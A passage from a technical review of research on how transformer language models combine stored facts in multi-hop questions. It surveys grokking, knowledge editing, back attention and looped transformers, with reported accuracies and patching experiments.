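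The paper also examined what changes at layer 5 when the model begins to generalise. For a question like "Imagine, performer, spouse", the researchers replaced the state at "performer" with one from another single fact that also leads to John Lennon, such as "Jealous Guy, performer", and checked whether the model still gave the original answer. The replacement state can't have supplied that answer, because its prompt never mentions a spouse. Early in training, the swap usually changed the answer, so the model's representation of Lennon depended on which song had led to him. Later the states became interchangeable, first for practised facts and then for isolated ones. Accuracy on each kind of first hop rose at about the same time as its states became interchangeable.

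Ye and colleagues used a stricter patching test, in which the copied state had to change the answer. For example, a patch that copied Lennon's state into "Thriller, performer, birthplace" would succeed if the model answered "Liverpool". These patches worked mainly at the first relation in the middle layers, and almost never during memorisation.

Both papers show that the model uses the bridge entity once it can generalise. They also show that a good representation of it isn't enough. In the third row of the table, the model represents the bridge entity correctly and still fails.

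### Giving the upper layers the facts

If the upper layers lack the isolated facts, supplying them there should fix the failure. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested this after ordinary training by feeding layer-5 states for an entity and a relation directly into layer 6 and training layers 6 to 8 to produce the object of the isolated fact. Although the paper added no two-hop questions about isolated facts, accuracy improved substantially on both kinds of question in which the second fact was isolated. This is the most direct evidence that the facts were missing from the upper layers, or at least that those layers couldn't retrieve them.

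Wang and colleagues had tried a simpler remedy, sharing weights between the first four layers and the last four, so that anything the lower half learns is also present in the upper half. The model did learn to combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than practised ones.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeated this with invented facts and with real ones from Wikidata. With shared weights, the GPT-type model correctly answered 97% of the questions about invented facts in which only the second fact was isolated and 84% of those in which both were, though an appendix gives the second figure as about 60%. With real facts, the scores were 79% and 66%. Sharing weights makes the facts available in both halves of the model, but the upper half must also be able to use the lower half's representation of the bridge entity. The researchers found that the two halves represented entities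 similarly when they shared weights, but not after ordinary training.

### Teaching the model that Lennon is Lennon

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) changed the training data but not the architecture. They trained models only on single facts, with no two-hop questions. Nothing in this data pushes a model to represent an entity the same way when it is the answer to one fact and when it is the subject of another. They demonstrated this in GPT-2 by taking the hidden state from the end of a prompt like "Imagine, performer" and inserting it in place of "John Lennon" in "John Lennon, spouse". The model failed to produce "Yoko Ono".

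The proposed remedy, the identity bridge, is an extra training task in which the model sees each bridge entity and has to repeat it. With this training, the models could answer two-hop questions. They scored nearly 100% on the simplest dataset, where each subject leads to only one answer.

Lin and colleagues explain the effect with a model so simple that it can't work in steps. Each input token has a row of scores for the possible outputs, and the model adds the rows:

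scores(Imagine, performer, spouse) = W[Imagine] + W[performer] + W[spouse]

The identity task raises the score for "John Lennon" in Lennon's own row, and the second fact raises the score for "Yoko Ono" there. The first fact raises the score for "John Lennon" in the row for "Imagine". Gradient descent favours a matrix W built from few independent patterns, so the row for "Imagine" takes on part of Lennon's pattern, including a higher score for Ono. The row for "spouse" then gives higher scores to people who are answers to second hops, and the row for "Imagine" determines which of them scores highest. Lin and colleagues prove that for the simplest dataset, under a technical assumption and with enough entities, the right answer always scores highest with the identity task and never does without it.

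The model has therefore learned a shortcut from "Imagine" to Ono without ever seeing them together. Experiments that filter out shortcuts by checking whether two entities occur in the same document could miss this kind. OLMo 7B's few successes are still good evidence against a memorised association, but the model could have formed an association in this indirect way.

GPT-2 may not work like the simple model. Lin and colleagues infer that it does partly because the accuracy of both fell in parallel as the number of answers each subject could lead to rose from one to nine. When they gave GPT-2 smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay, its accuracy held up better, and its states for "Imagine, performer" moved closer to those for "John Lennon", making them look more like a real bridge entity.

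The identity task may not help much in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where each entity begins about 400 two-hop questions. It also seems to help only with the entities it includes. When Lin and colleagues kept the task for only some of the bridge entities, accuracy closely followed the proportion kept, so the models hadn't learned a general ability to treat outputs as inputs. Large language models can already repeat a name, and Lin and colleagues suggest that they learn something like the identity bridge from ordinary text. If so, the lack of such a task can't be the main reason large language models fail at two-hop questions.

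### More hops need far more examples

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended this kind of experiment to three and four hops. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on 500 invented people and 20 relations, with English questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The training data always included every individual fact.

The table gives the smallest tested number of training questions at which the model answered more than 80% of unseen questions correctly. In the curriculum, the model trained on two-hop questions first and on longer ones in later stages.

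| Hops | Possible questions | Needed without a curriculum | Needed with a curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | – |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

Each extra hop required ten times as many questions. Accuracy also rose abruptly, from 6% with a million four-hop questions to 100% with two million. In a smaller dataset with ten relations, the number of questions required grew fivefold with the first extra hop and fourfold with the next. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, which is reasonable, although they had only three points per dataset and tested widely spaced amounts of data.

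Questions with more hops seem to need more training data because of the number of possible combinations, rather than the length of the chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the amount of data that had been enough for two-hop questions.

The curriculum cut the number of four-hop questions needed from 2 million to 100,000. It also used 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, for a total of 232,000. Mixing the same easier questions into the data from the start didn't reduce the 2 million four-hop questions needed, though it helped in the smaller dataset. With the curriculum, the lookups for later hops developed on top of those the model already had, whereas without it the lookups for the first three hops appeared together, about 17,000 steps into training.

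These perfect scores are consistent with the failure on isolated facts because the unseen questions in the two-hop data are new combinations of practised facts. Each fact that can serve as the second hop appears in about ten training questions on average.

Yao and colleagues also ran an unusually clean patching experiment on the four-hop model. They copied a hidden state from another question in which only one of the entities along the chain was different. When that entity was a bridge entity, both questions had the same final answer, so a direct association with the answer should have survived the patch. Instead, the probability of the right answer fell. The first bridge entity mattered most at layer 1 of 12 and the second at layers 2 and 3, with later hops in deeper layers. This is what the hop-by-hop account predicts. (Depth also limited the number of hops: a two-layer model managed only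 31% on two-hop questions in the smaller dataset, and a three-layer model 96%.)

### From invented facts to ordinary text

The layer numbers from these experiments don't carry over to large language models. The first bridge entity is in place by layer 1 of 12 in one experiment but at layer 5 of 8 in another, which isn't shallow. The bridge entities all formed at the last token position in the model that Yao and colleagues trained, whereas Biran and colleagues often found them at the subject position in pretrained models. Most of the invented names are also single tokens, so the shallow layers don't have to assemble them. When Wang and colleagues gave each entity a two-token name, generalisation took longer but still occurred.

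The training also differs from pretraining, in which a large language model doesn't normally make a thousand passes through its data and sees far fewer combined facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites Abramov and colleagues, who found that a dataset of real two-hop questions had only about 0.5 questions per fact. At that ratio, by the count of stored entries above, two lookups would have little or no advantage over memorising. When Abramov and colleagues added data to raise the ratio to 6.25, their model generalised to new combinations of practised facts but still failed on isolated ones.

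Starting from a pretrained model doesn't remove the need for data. When Yao and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a pretrained GPT-2, it again needed 200,000 questions for three hops and 2 million for four. But that model is tiny by current standards, and the facts were still invented.

The experiments may explain two patterns in larger models. Yang and colleagues found much stronger evidence for the first hop than for the second, as one would expect if many facts were available in the lower layers but not in the upper ones. Models also combine facts far better when the bridge entity is a country than when it is a year. A sentence such as "the singer's home country, whose capital is Rome" gives a model practice in using a country's capital as a second hop. Training text probably contains many such sentences about countries and few about who won a prize in the year someone was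 born. Nobody has counted these sentences in a pretraining corpus and compared the counts with a model's two-hop answers.

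## Why do newly added facts fail in two-hop questions?

Developers can teach a pretrained model a new fact by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on sentences that state the fact. The model can then usually repeat the fact, but it often can't combine it with other facts. For example, after learning that a figure skater is a citizen of Latvia, it may still fail to name the official language of her country. The small models in the last section had to train on many two-hop questions to learn to combine facts, and sentences that only state a new fact don't provide that training.

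### One invented fact or two

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on all of them. For 450 pairs, the training data also contained the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without a chain of thought. They kept the two-hop questions about the other 243 pairs for testing.

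All four models recalled the single facts and could combine them in a chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, they did no better than chance on the test questions. In the two open models, the loss was about the same for the right answers as for answers shuffled between questions, so the models hadn't learned to give the right answers even slightly higher probability. An earlier version of the paper called this failure the two-hop curse.

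The experiments on models trained from scratch predict this result. The test facts appeared only on their own, like the isolated facts in those experiments. The other facts had an average of 0.5 two-hop questions per fact, compared with 7.2 in the main run by Wang and colleagues. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio may be too low, but add that it may be no higher in ordinary pretraining data.

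The models did better when only the first fact was invented. The researchers wrote 17 sets of about 20 facts linking fictional people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one set at a time and asked questions such as who created her favourite language. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real second facts, but answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions.

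Balesni and colleagues conclude that a model can combine two separately learned facts if one of them is natural, but they tested only an invented first fact with a natural second one. In models trained from scratch, the opposite arrangement was the one that failed.

The 20% also includes some lucky guesses. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), a single-author preprint, repeated this test and also measured accuracy before fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 8% to 17% for Llama 3 8B, but only from 9% to 11% for Qwen2.5 7B.

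A model could also answer a two-hop question about two invented facts if they appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. But a shared document allows a shortcut, and facts in the prompt don't need to be recalled, so neither case shows that a model can combine separately stored facts.

### Putting the facts in the right layers

One possible cause is that the model stores the second fact in shallower layers than the first. Balesni and colleagues doubted that this was the only obstacle, because if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the model should then answer about half of the questions.

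They tested the idea by controlling which of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers could learn each fact:

1. They trained the model on the first facts and let only layers 0 to 12 change.
2. They trained it on the second facts and let only layers 12 to 24 change.
3. They trained all the layers on the two-hop questions.
4. They went through these three stages a second time.

The model still failed. The loss on new two-hop questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

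The test has some weaknesses. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts, so it had fewer facts to combine. The third stage could have changed where some facts were stored. Restricting a fact to layers 0 to 12 doesn't guarantee that "Hay" is available by layer 12, because the model may need the frozen layers above to turn what the lower layers have learned into the name. Even so, the result counts against the idea that storing two facts in the right order is enough.

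Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model represents "Hay" in one form as an answer but needs it in another form as a subject. Lin and colleagues found a mismatch like this in GPT-2. It may also explain why a similar intervention succeeded in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, where the upper layers learned isolated facts directly from the states the lower layers produced.

Balesni and colleagues also tried to make the bridge entity form by layer 10. They added a training loss that pushed the hidden state at the end of the entity's description towards either the output or the input representation of its name. The loss worked for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment didn't show what the model could do once the entity had formed.

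### Edits to shallow layers

Knowledge editing provides the missing comparison, because an edited fact can be the first or last step in answering a question. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of changing the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The new fact is the first step in answering a question about the mayor of Spain's capital, and the last step in answering one about the capital of the country where Picasso held citizenship.

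They tested GPT-J with PMET, which is a later method of the same type as ROME and changes shallow MLP sublayers. Shi split questions in the same way for AlphaEdit, which also changes shallow MLP sublayers but adds a constraint to protect other facts. Both studies used MQuAKE questions.

| Editor | Model | New fact first | New fact last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | GPT-J | 64% | 3% |
| AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 9% |
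| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 30% | 6% |
| AlphaEdit | Qwen3 8B | 39% | 12% |

With its original facts, GPT-J had answered 51% of the first kind of question and 42% of the second. The edited fact was therefore at least as useful as the original in the first hop, but almost useless in the second. Models trained from scratch showed the same asymmetry.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to depth. On their account, the bridge entity "Spain" reaches the last position only in the middle layers, so the model looks up the capital in deeper MLP sublayers, where the old fact is still intact. Shi instead attributes the failure to AlphaEdit tying the new fact to the subject's name. The question about Picasso does not include the word "Spain", so the model may never produce the activations that trigger the edit, at any depth.

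The tracing experiments don't settle this. Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and found that the bridge entity peaked at the last position in layers 15 to 17 and the answer peaked there in layers 21 to 24. When they removed the bridge entity from the hidden state, as Li and colleagues had done in LLaMA-2, the answer became less probable, mainly for removals in layers 17 to 19.

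To show that MLP sublayers retrieve the second fact, they also removed the bridge entity from individual MLP outputs. But they measured the answer's probability in the same output they had altered, so similar output vectors for "Spain" and "Madrid" could explain the effect.

### Editing deeper layers as well

Zhang and colleagues' editing experiments are more informative. Their method, IFMET, first edits the shallow layers with an ordinary prompt ("The capital city of Spain is"), then edits deeper MLP sublayers with a two-hop prompt, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". They also tested variants of the method.

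| Edits to GPT-J | Multi-hop accuracy | Recall of the new fact |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow layers only (PMET) | 15.9% | 88.2% |
| Second edit in shallow layers, two-hop prompt | 15.1% | 99.6% |
| Second edit in deeper layers, one-hop prompt | 17.7% | 100% |
| Second edit in deeper layers, two-hop prompt (IFMET) | 28.4% | 99.6% |
| Deeper layers only, two-hop prompt | 23.1% | 66.6% |

Editing deeper layers with a one-hop prompt helps very little, and editing shallow layers with a two-hop prompt doesn't help at all. So both explanations seem partly right. The fact has to be in deeper layers, and those layers have to respond to the form the bridge entity takes in a two-hop question. This also fits the failed placement test, in which the second facts were in later layers but had been learned from one-hop questions.

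On the 3,000-question version of MQuAKE, without a chain of thought, IFMET raised accuracy from 7% to 33% when the new fact came last. The model still gave the old answer to 24% of these questions, down from 42% with PMET. When the new fact came first, accuracy rose from 12% to 20%. However, Zhang and colleagues built their two-hop prompts from MQuAKE's facts. Some of these prompts may have been close to the test questions, in which case the edit could have taught the model the answer directly.

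### Choosing the layers by attribution

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, choose the layers to edit by scoring individual MLP units. They distinguish value neurons, which make the answer more probable, from query neurons, which activate value neurons in later layers:

value score = log P(answer | h + v) − log P(answer | h)

query score = v · k

Here h is the hidden state, v is the vector that a unit adds to it, and k is the key of a later unit. ACE edits the layers with the highest value scores and then those with the highest query scores.

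On a subset of MQuAKE that the original models could answer, ACE scored 46% in GPT-J and 58% in Qwen3 8B, compared with 37% and 21% for PMET. ACE's lead over the best competing method, which wasn't PMET for either model, was about 8 points in GPT-J and 29 in Qwen3 8B. But on questions with a single edited fact in GPT-J, ACE scored 45%, below PMET (49%) and another method, MEMIT (64%).

These scores are weak evidence about single-pass answering, because the test prompts asked for a chain of thought. The layer numbers are also uncertain. GPT-J's query layers are 16 to 18 and its value layers are 28 to 30 in the analysis, although the model has only 28 layers, but they are 3 to 8 and 26 to 28 in the experimental settings. The ablations still suggest that both types matter, since leaving out the three main query layers lowered GPT-J's score by 17% and leaving out the two main value layers lowered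 it by 27%.

### When the second hop uses the bridge entity

Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness to PMET and AlphaEdit. Shi found that fine-tuned models correctly answered 81% to 89% of MQuAKE questions that end in the new fact, but only about 30% of 213 questions in which the new fact comes first and a known fact follows.

The fine-tuned models' high score isn't good evidence that they combine facts. Fine-tuning trains a model to produce the new answer, and the model may then give that answer to almost any related question. On the 213 questions, 25% to 56% of the errors named the new bridge entity itself, such as "Latvia" when the question asked for a language.

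Shi inserted the bridge entity into unedited models at different layers to find out when a model needs it. Shi took the entity's hidden state from a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Latvia", and inserted it at the same layer, at the end of the phrase describing the entity. In a second experiment, Shi blocked later tokens from attending to this position from a given layer onward, and looked for the point after which at least 90% of correct answers stayed correct. The preprint calls the range of layers that the model draws on the "reading window".

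| Model | Layers | Layers where inserting the entity works best | Accuracy without it | Best accuracy with it | Accuracy when the question names it | Reading ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 2–10 | 6% | 20% | 34% | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 0–10 | 3% | 26% | 33% | 18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 6–12 | 4% | 20% | 22% | 26 |

This comes close to directly testing timing, which back-patching couldn't do, because it inserts the same entity at successively later layers, each time in a form natural to that layer. Shi describes the second hop as starting to read in the middle layers, so the bridge entity has to be in place by about the end of the shallow third to be fully useful, and inserting it much later hardly helps. The averages Biran and colleagues found for Llama 3 8B, layer 8.9 in right answers and 11.9 in wrong ones, lie on either side of this limit. That may be a coincidence,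 because the two studies used different questions and methods.

Blocking attention to this position from the early layers onward removed only 40% to 48% of the correct answers. The rest must have come through a shortcut or from information at other tokens.

### Making the phrase resemble the entity

Fine-tuning on the skater's new citizenship teaches the model to answer "Latvia", but Shi found that after such edits the hidden state at the end of a phrase like "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" usually doesn't resemble the state for the new entity. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5 7B, it was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and in only 38% after fine-tuning.

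The proposed remedy, LEGIBLE, adds a loss that makes the two states similar:

L_read = ‖h(phrase) − e(Latvia)‖² / ‖e(Latvia)‖²

Here h(phrase) is the state at the end of the phrase in the model being trained, and e(Latvia) is the original model's state for "Latvia" in the neutral sentence. Both come from the layer where reading ends, such as layer 24 in Qwen2.5 7B. A second loss, L_keep, uses the same kind of distance to hold the phrases for three other people near their original states, so that they don't become Latvian too. The total is:

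L = L_text + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_text is the ordinary loss on sentences stating the fact, and the weight w is 3. The training data contains no two-hop questions.

The table shows accuracy on the 213 questions. The first row uses the original facts, which the model learned in pretraining. CaKE adds practice questions that another language model wrote for each edit. In self-distillation, the model writes its own practice questions and answers them with the new fact in the prompt.

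| Source of the first fact | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| Self-distillation | 34% | 38% | 38% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The model did better on two-hop questions with facts added by LEGIBLE than with facts it already knew. The scoring was generous, since it accepted the right answer anywhere in a short output and allowed two attempts with different wordings. When Shi required the right answer in the first clause and rejected outputs that also named the bridge entity or the old answer, the scores for Qwen2.5 7B fell to 50% for LEGIBLE, 35% for the original facts and 15% for fine-tuning, but their order stayed the same. After editing with LEGIBLE, Qwen2.5 7B kept only 66% of the related facts it had known before, compared with 42%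 after fine-tuning and 98% after AlphaEdit.

Patching supports the explanation. When Shi replaced the state at the end of the phrase with the one for the new entity, the accuracy of the other fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B rose from between 21% and 28% to about 55%. With the state for the old entity or an unrelated one, their accuracy was at most 20%. Putting the old entity's state back into the LEGIBLE models lowered their accuracy from just over 50% to between 12% and 31%. The question named the same person throughout, so a shortcut from her name alone can't explain these changes.

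The choice of target also matters. With the same layer and weight, a target based on the output vector for "Latvia" gave 22% to 23%, while one based on its input embedding gave 25% to 27%. This may explain why the two extra losses that Balesni and colleagues tried didn't work. On their test with invented people and real things, LEGIBLE reached 49% in Llama 3 8B and 41% in Qwen2.5 7B.

However, MLP sublayers also add attributes to a subject's hidden state, so the state for "Latvia" at layer 24 may already include "Latvian" and "Riga". Matching that state could supply the second fact along with the bridge entity, which might partly explain why LEGIBLE outperforms the model's own knowledge. Training with a target from layer 10, where fewer attributes should have built up, gave scores of 57% to 59% in Qwen2.5 7B, still almost twice the score for fine-tuning. Attributes added in later layers therefore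 can't explain most of the gain.

### Too little practice or the wrong representation?

CaKE and self-distillation are based on the idea that a model needs practice in reasoning with a new fact. Shi argues that the model can already reason, but that fine-tuning stores the fact in the wrong form. The results on the 213 questions favour Shi's explanation, because CaKE did no better overall than fine-tuning and self-distillation added only four to eight points.

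The developer of a competing method measured the CaKE scores, but used CaKE's published training data and protocol. On the standard multi-hop measure, where most questions end in the new fact, CaKE beat fine-tuning by four to seven points. The new fact is always the first hop in the 213 questions, so they also can't show whether practice helps a model use a new fact as the second hop.

The two views are also more compatible than they seem. In models trained from scratch, practice on two-hop questions changed how the model represented the bridge entity, but only after thousands of questions and very long training. A few practice questions about one edited fact may not be enough to produce the change that LEGIBLE makes directly.

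Shi also applied LEGIBLE to facts that Qwen2.5 7B already knew. On 203 two-hop questions for which the model knew both facts, accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, although the training didn't include the second relations. Fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered accuracy to 57%. Some failures on known facts therefore seem to come from how the model represents the bridge entity. The target may again have supplied the entity's attributes as well as its identity, so the test doesn't show how many of these failures a better representation of identity alone would fix.

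## Does running the same layers again allow more hops?

If a model can recall facts only in its shallow layers, a bridge entity that forms in a later layer has to return to the shallow ones before the model can recall a fact about it. Researchers can return it by back-patching, which copies a hidden state into an earlier layer. A model can also write the entity out and read it back as input, and some architectures return it to earlier layers within a single pass.

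### What a written step saves

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large a transformer needs to be to answer k-hop questions. It assumes N entities and R relations. Under each relation, every entity has exactly one answer, and no two entities share an answer. The facts are otherwise random, so the model can't save space by learning regularities.

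A single layer is enough for one hop because the embeddings can hold the facts. Lennon's embedding, for example, would contain one block of numbers that identifies his spouse and another that identifies his mother. The MLP sublayer then only has to select the block that matches the relation. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that embeddings with 6R log N + 1 numbers are long enough for this.

For k hops, they describe two designs that answer immediately and one that uses a chain of thought.

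| Design | Layers | Embedding length grows with | MLP width grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one fact per layer | k | k + log N + log R | NR |
| Store all k-hop answers in advance | k | Rᵏ log N + k | Rᵏ log N |
| Chain of thought | 1 | R log N + k | R log N |

Suppose there are 1,000 entities and 10 relations. In the first design, each layer needs a table of all 10,000 facts, so a four-hop model stores every fact four times, which extends the second copies seen in the grokking experiments. In the second design, each entity's embedding has to hold the answers to 100 two-hop questions, or 10,000 four-hop questions. With a chain of thought, each embedding only has to hold the entity's own ten facts. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the next step starts from Lennon's embedding, which contains the facts about him.

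Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a lower bound for models that answer every question correctly without written steps, when there are at least two hops and two relations:

W ≥ max{ (R − 1) N log₂(N/e) − ND, p [Rᵏ(log₂N − 1) − D] } − RD

Here W is the number of bits in the attention and MLP weights, D is the number of bits in one embedding, e is about 2.718, and p is N / 2R²ᵏ rounded down. The first term is roughly the information in all the facts minus what the embeddings can hold. The second covers p entities whose possible k-hop answers don't overlap, and counts the answers that don't fit in those entities' embeddings. In both cases, the weights have to supply the rest. But the second term is zero if N is less than 2R²ᵏ, which is 200 million entities for ten relations and four hops.

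Ravfogel and colleagues tested the designs by training one-layer models on 2,048 entities, with embeddings of 256 numbers. With a chain of thought, the models were nearly perfect on up to four hops and 16 relations. Without one, accuracy fell sharply as the number of hops and relations grew. They attribute this to the embeddings being too short. But the lower bound is negative for all of these multi-hop settings, so it doesn't rule out success. The models also had only one layer, while both designs without a chain of thought use k layers, so having too few layers could explain the failure just as well.

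In pretrained models, facts are easier to read from a later layer than from the input embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues used linear probes on five such models. For facts about people, the probes scored 0.44 on the input embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer, where 1 means the right answer always ranks first. Writing out an intermediate step probably helps these models mainly because the entity then passes through the early layers again.

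### Attending to later layers

*Back Attention* proposes a way to return information to a shallow layer without writing anything:

1. The model processes the prompt as usual and keeps the hidden states from every layer.
2. At one shallow layer, such as layer 6, each token computes its attention query from that layer's input. The keys and values come from the stored outputs of that layer and all higher layers.
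3. The model adds the result to the layer's input and computes the pass again.

The formula is the usual one for attention, except that it uses two sets of hidden states:

B = softmax( (h_s W_Q)(h_t W_K)ᵀ / √d′ ) h_t W_V W_O

Here h_s is the shallow layer's input, h_t contains the hidden states from the higher layers, d′ is the length of a query, and the W matrices are learned. The model learns which states to bring back, unlike in back-patching. For "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the last position at layer 6 attended to layers 27 to 30 at "mother", where information about the bridge entity should be available.

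The researchers added this module to four pretrained models and trained only the module. *Back Attention* reports that accuracy on the two-hop questions from Biran and colleagues rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B, and from between 6% and 9% to between 37% and 43% in the other three models. On a set of arithmetic word problems, Llama 3 8B improved from 21% to 89%. The original models had no extra training on these tasks, so some of the gains may come from learning the type of question or the expected form of the answer. A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions would show how much of the gains is due to back attention.

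An experiment with addition has a better control. A one-layer transformer trained from scratch scored 83.8%, and a two-layer transformer scored 92.5%. A one-layer transformer with back attention, which runs its layer twice, scored 93.8% with 57% of the two-layer model's parameters, so reusing a layer worked about as well as adding a new one. But most sums follow a rule, so this experiment doesn't test recall of arbitrary facts.

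### Looped transformers

A looped transformer returns to its early layers by running the same block of layers several times:

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾)

Here h⁽ʳ⁾ contains the hidden states after r loops, and f is the whole block. A four-layer block run six times has an unrolled depth of 24 layers but the weights of only four. A fact stored anywhere in the block is available in every loop, as with the weight sharing Wang and colleagues tried in their grokking study.

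In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped models on the same kind of data. A model with a four-layer block and two loops needed about 7,000 passes through the data to learn to combine facts it had seen only separately. With four loops, it needed about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer model, which has the same unrolled depth as the two-loop model, never learned to do this.

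Kohli and colleagues tested longer chains using 200 entities, 10 relations and a curriculum that added one hop each time the model got 95% of unseen questions right. A model trained with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one trained with eight loops learned up to 16. When the number of loops varied between two and eight during training, the model reached 22 hops. Most of that model's training steps went into the first few hops. It needed more than 1.3 million steps for chains of up to four hops, but fewer than 8,000 for each of the last three.

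Running extra loops after training extended the range further, to 17 hops for the six-loop model and 24 for the eight-loop model. Ordinary models with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned shorter chains than looped models of the same unrolled depth, and didn't generalise to longer chains than those in training. Beyond a certain number of loops, however, the score of the right answer fell relative to that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, a problem that Kohli and colleagues call overthinking.

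Models did much better on an earlier version of the dataset, but this turned out to come from a shortcut. Models trained on chains of up to 40 hops still did well at 80 hops. When Kohli and colleagues patched hidden states in a 60-hop question, only the last few relations had much effect on the answer. In the earlier dataset, a short sequence of relations at the end could nearly determine the answer, whatever the starting entity. The final dataset prevents this by making each relation one-to-one, so a relation never maps two different entities to the same one. The hop counts above come from the final dataset.

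### Replacing an entity in the middle of a chain

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, examined whether these models really work through the chain. They trained probes on the models from Kohli and colleagues and found that the bridge entities became readable in the order of the chain. To test whether the model uses them, they replaced one entity partway through ten-hop questions in the six-loop model:

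1. At the start of a loop, they found the last entity up to which the probes could read every entity in the chain with high confidence.
2. They chose a second chain, the donor, which had a different entity at this point but the same remaining relations.
3. They replaced part of the hidden state at the relation that leads to this entity, and let the model finish.

The replacement affects only the directions that the probe uses to tell entities apart:

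h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

P keeps 199 of the hidden state's 768 dimensions. As a control, the researchers made changes of the same size in 199 random dimensions. The table shows how often the final answer followed from the donor's entity.

| Start of loop | Position of the replaced entity in the chain | Entity replaced | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | First | 97% | 16% |
| 3 | Third | 94% | 19% |
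| 4 | Fifth or sixth | 79% | 10% |
| 5 | Eighth | 88% | 21% |

As in the Texas experiment, a shortcut from the unchanged prompt would have favoured the old answer. The donor's hidden state might already have contained the donor's final answer, but the timing is evidence against this. After one more loop, probes could decode the next two entities of the donor's chain in 81% to 98% of cases. For replacements in loops 1 to 4, the donor's answer almost never appeared before loop 5. This is strong evidence for hop-by-hop processing, although it comes from a single trained model.

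Massoli and colleagues also used donors that had reached the same entity by a different path. When the remaining relations were the same, the model kept its original answer in 99.57% to 99.87% of cases. So the path that led to Lennon hardly matters once the model has represented him. But this control can't rule out that the patch copies an answer, because two chains with the same entity and remaining relations have the same answer.

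### A readable entity in the wrong form

Looping makes a fact available again, but the model must also be able to use the bridge entity to find it. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by using two separate sets of 500 entities. The model saw every fact about the second set, but it saw two-hop questions only about the first.

A model with two loops answered 71.1% of the unseen questions about the first set but only 8.3% of those about the second. After the first loop, the logit lens gave the right bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both sets. But the average cosine similarity between the hidden state and the entity's embedding was only 0.33 for the first set and 0.27 for the second. The block had learned to look up facts from embeddings, and in the second loop it received a hidden state that differed from them.

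Fu and colleagues corrected this without further training. Between the loops, they mixed the hidden state with the embedding of the entity that it most strongly predicted:

h′ = (1 − α) h + α norm(embedding of the top token)

With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α at about 0.5, accuracy on both sets was close to 100%. The fact and the bridge entity must therefore have been available already. The correction works much like a chain of thought, which also turns a prediction into an embedding before the next step.

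The looped models in the study by Kohli and colleagues succeeded without this correction. The isolated facts in that study concerned entities that also appeared in practised facts, so the models could learn from other questions how to use each entity as a bridge. The second set in Fu and colleagues' experiment gave no such practice.

Fu and colleagues propose DiscoLoop, an architecture that adds a weighted average of the predicted tokens' embeddings after each loop except the last. It was nearly perfect on both sets, and reached about 95% on the second when the facts and questions were in English. Fu and colleagues also trained models with 440 million parameters on ordinary text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 over seven benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for a plain looped model, but none of the benchmarks specifically tests two-hop recall.

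### Looping in a pretrained model

Ouro is a family of looped language models trained on ordinary text. The 1.4-billion-parameter model runs its 24 layers four times, and the 2.6-billion-parameter model does the same with 48 layers. Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, gave both models short lists of facts such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue", and asked for the colour in Bob's box. With four possible colours, accuracy rose from 58% after the first loop to 94% after the third in the smaller model, and from 65% to 99.5% in the larger one. One-hop accuracy was already above 95% after the first loop, so the extra loops mainly helped the models combine facts.

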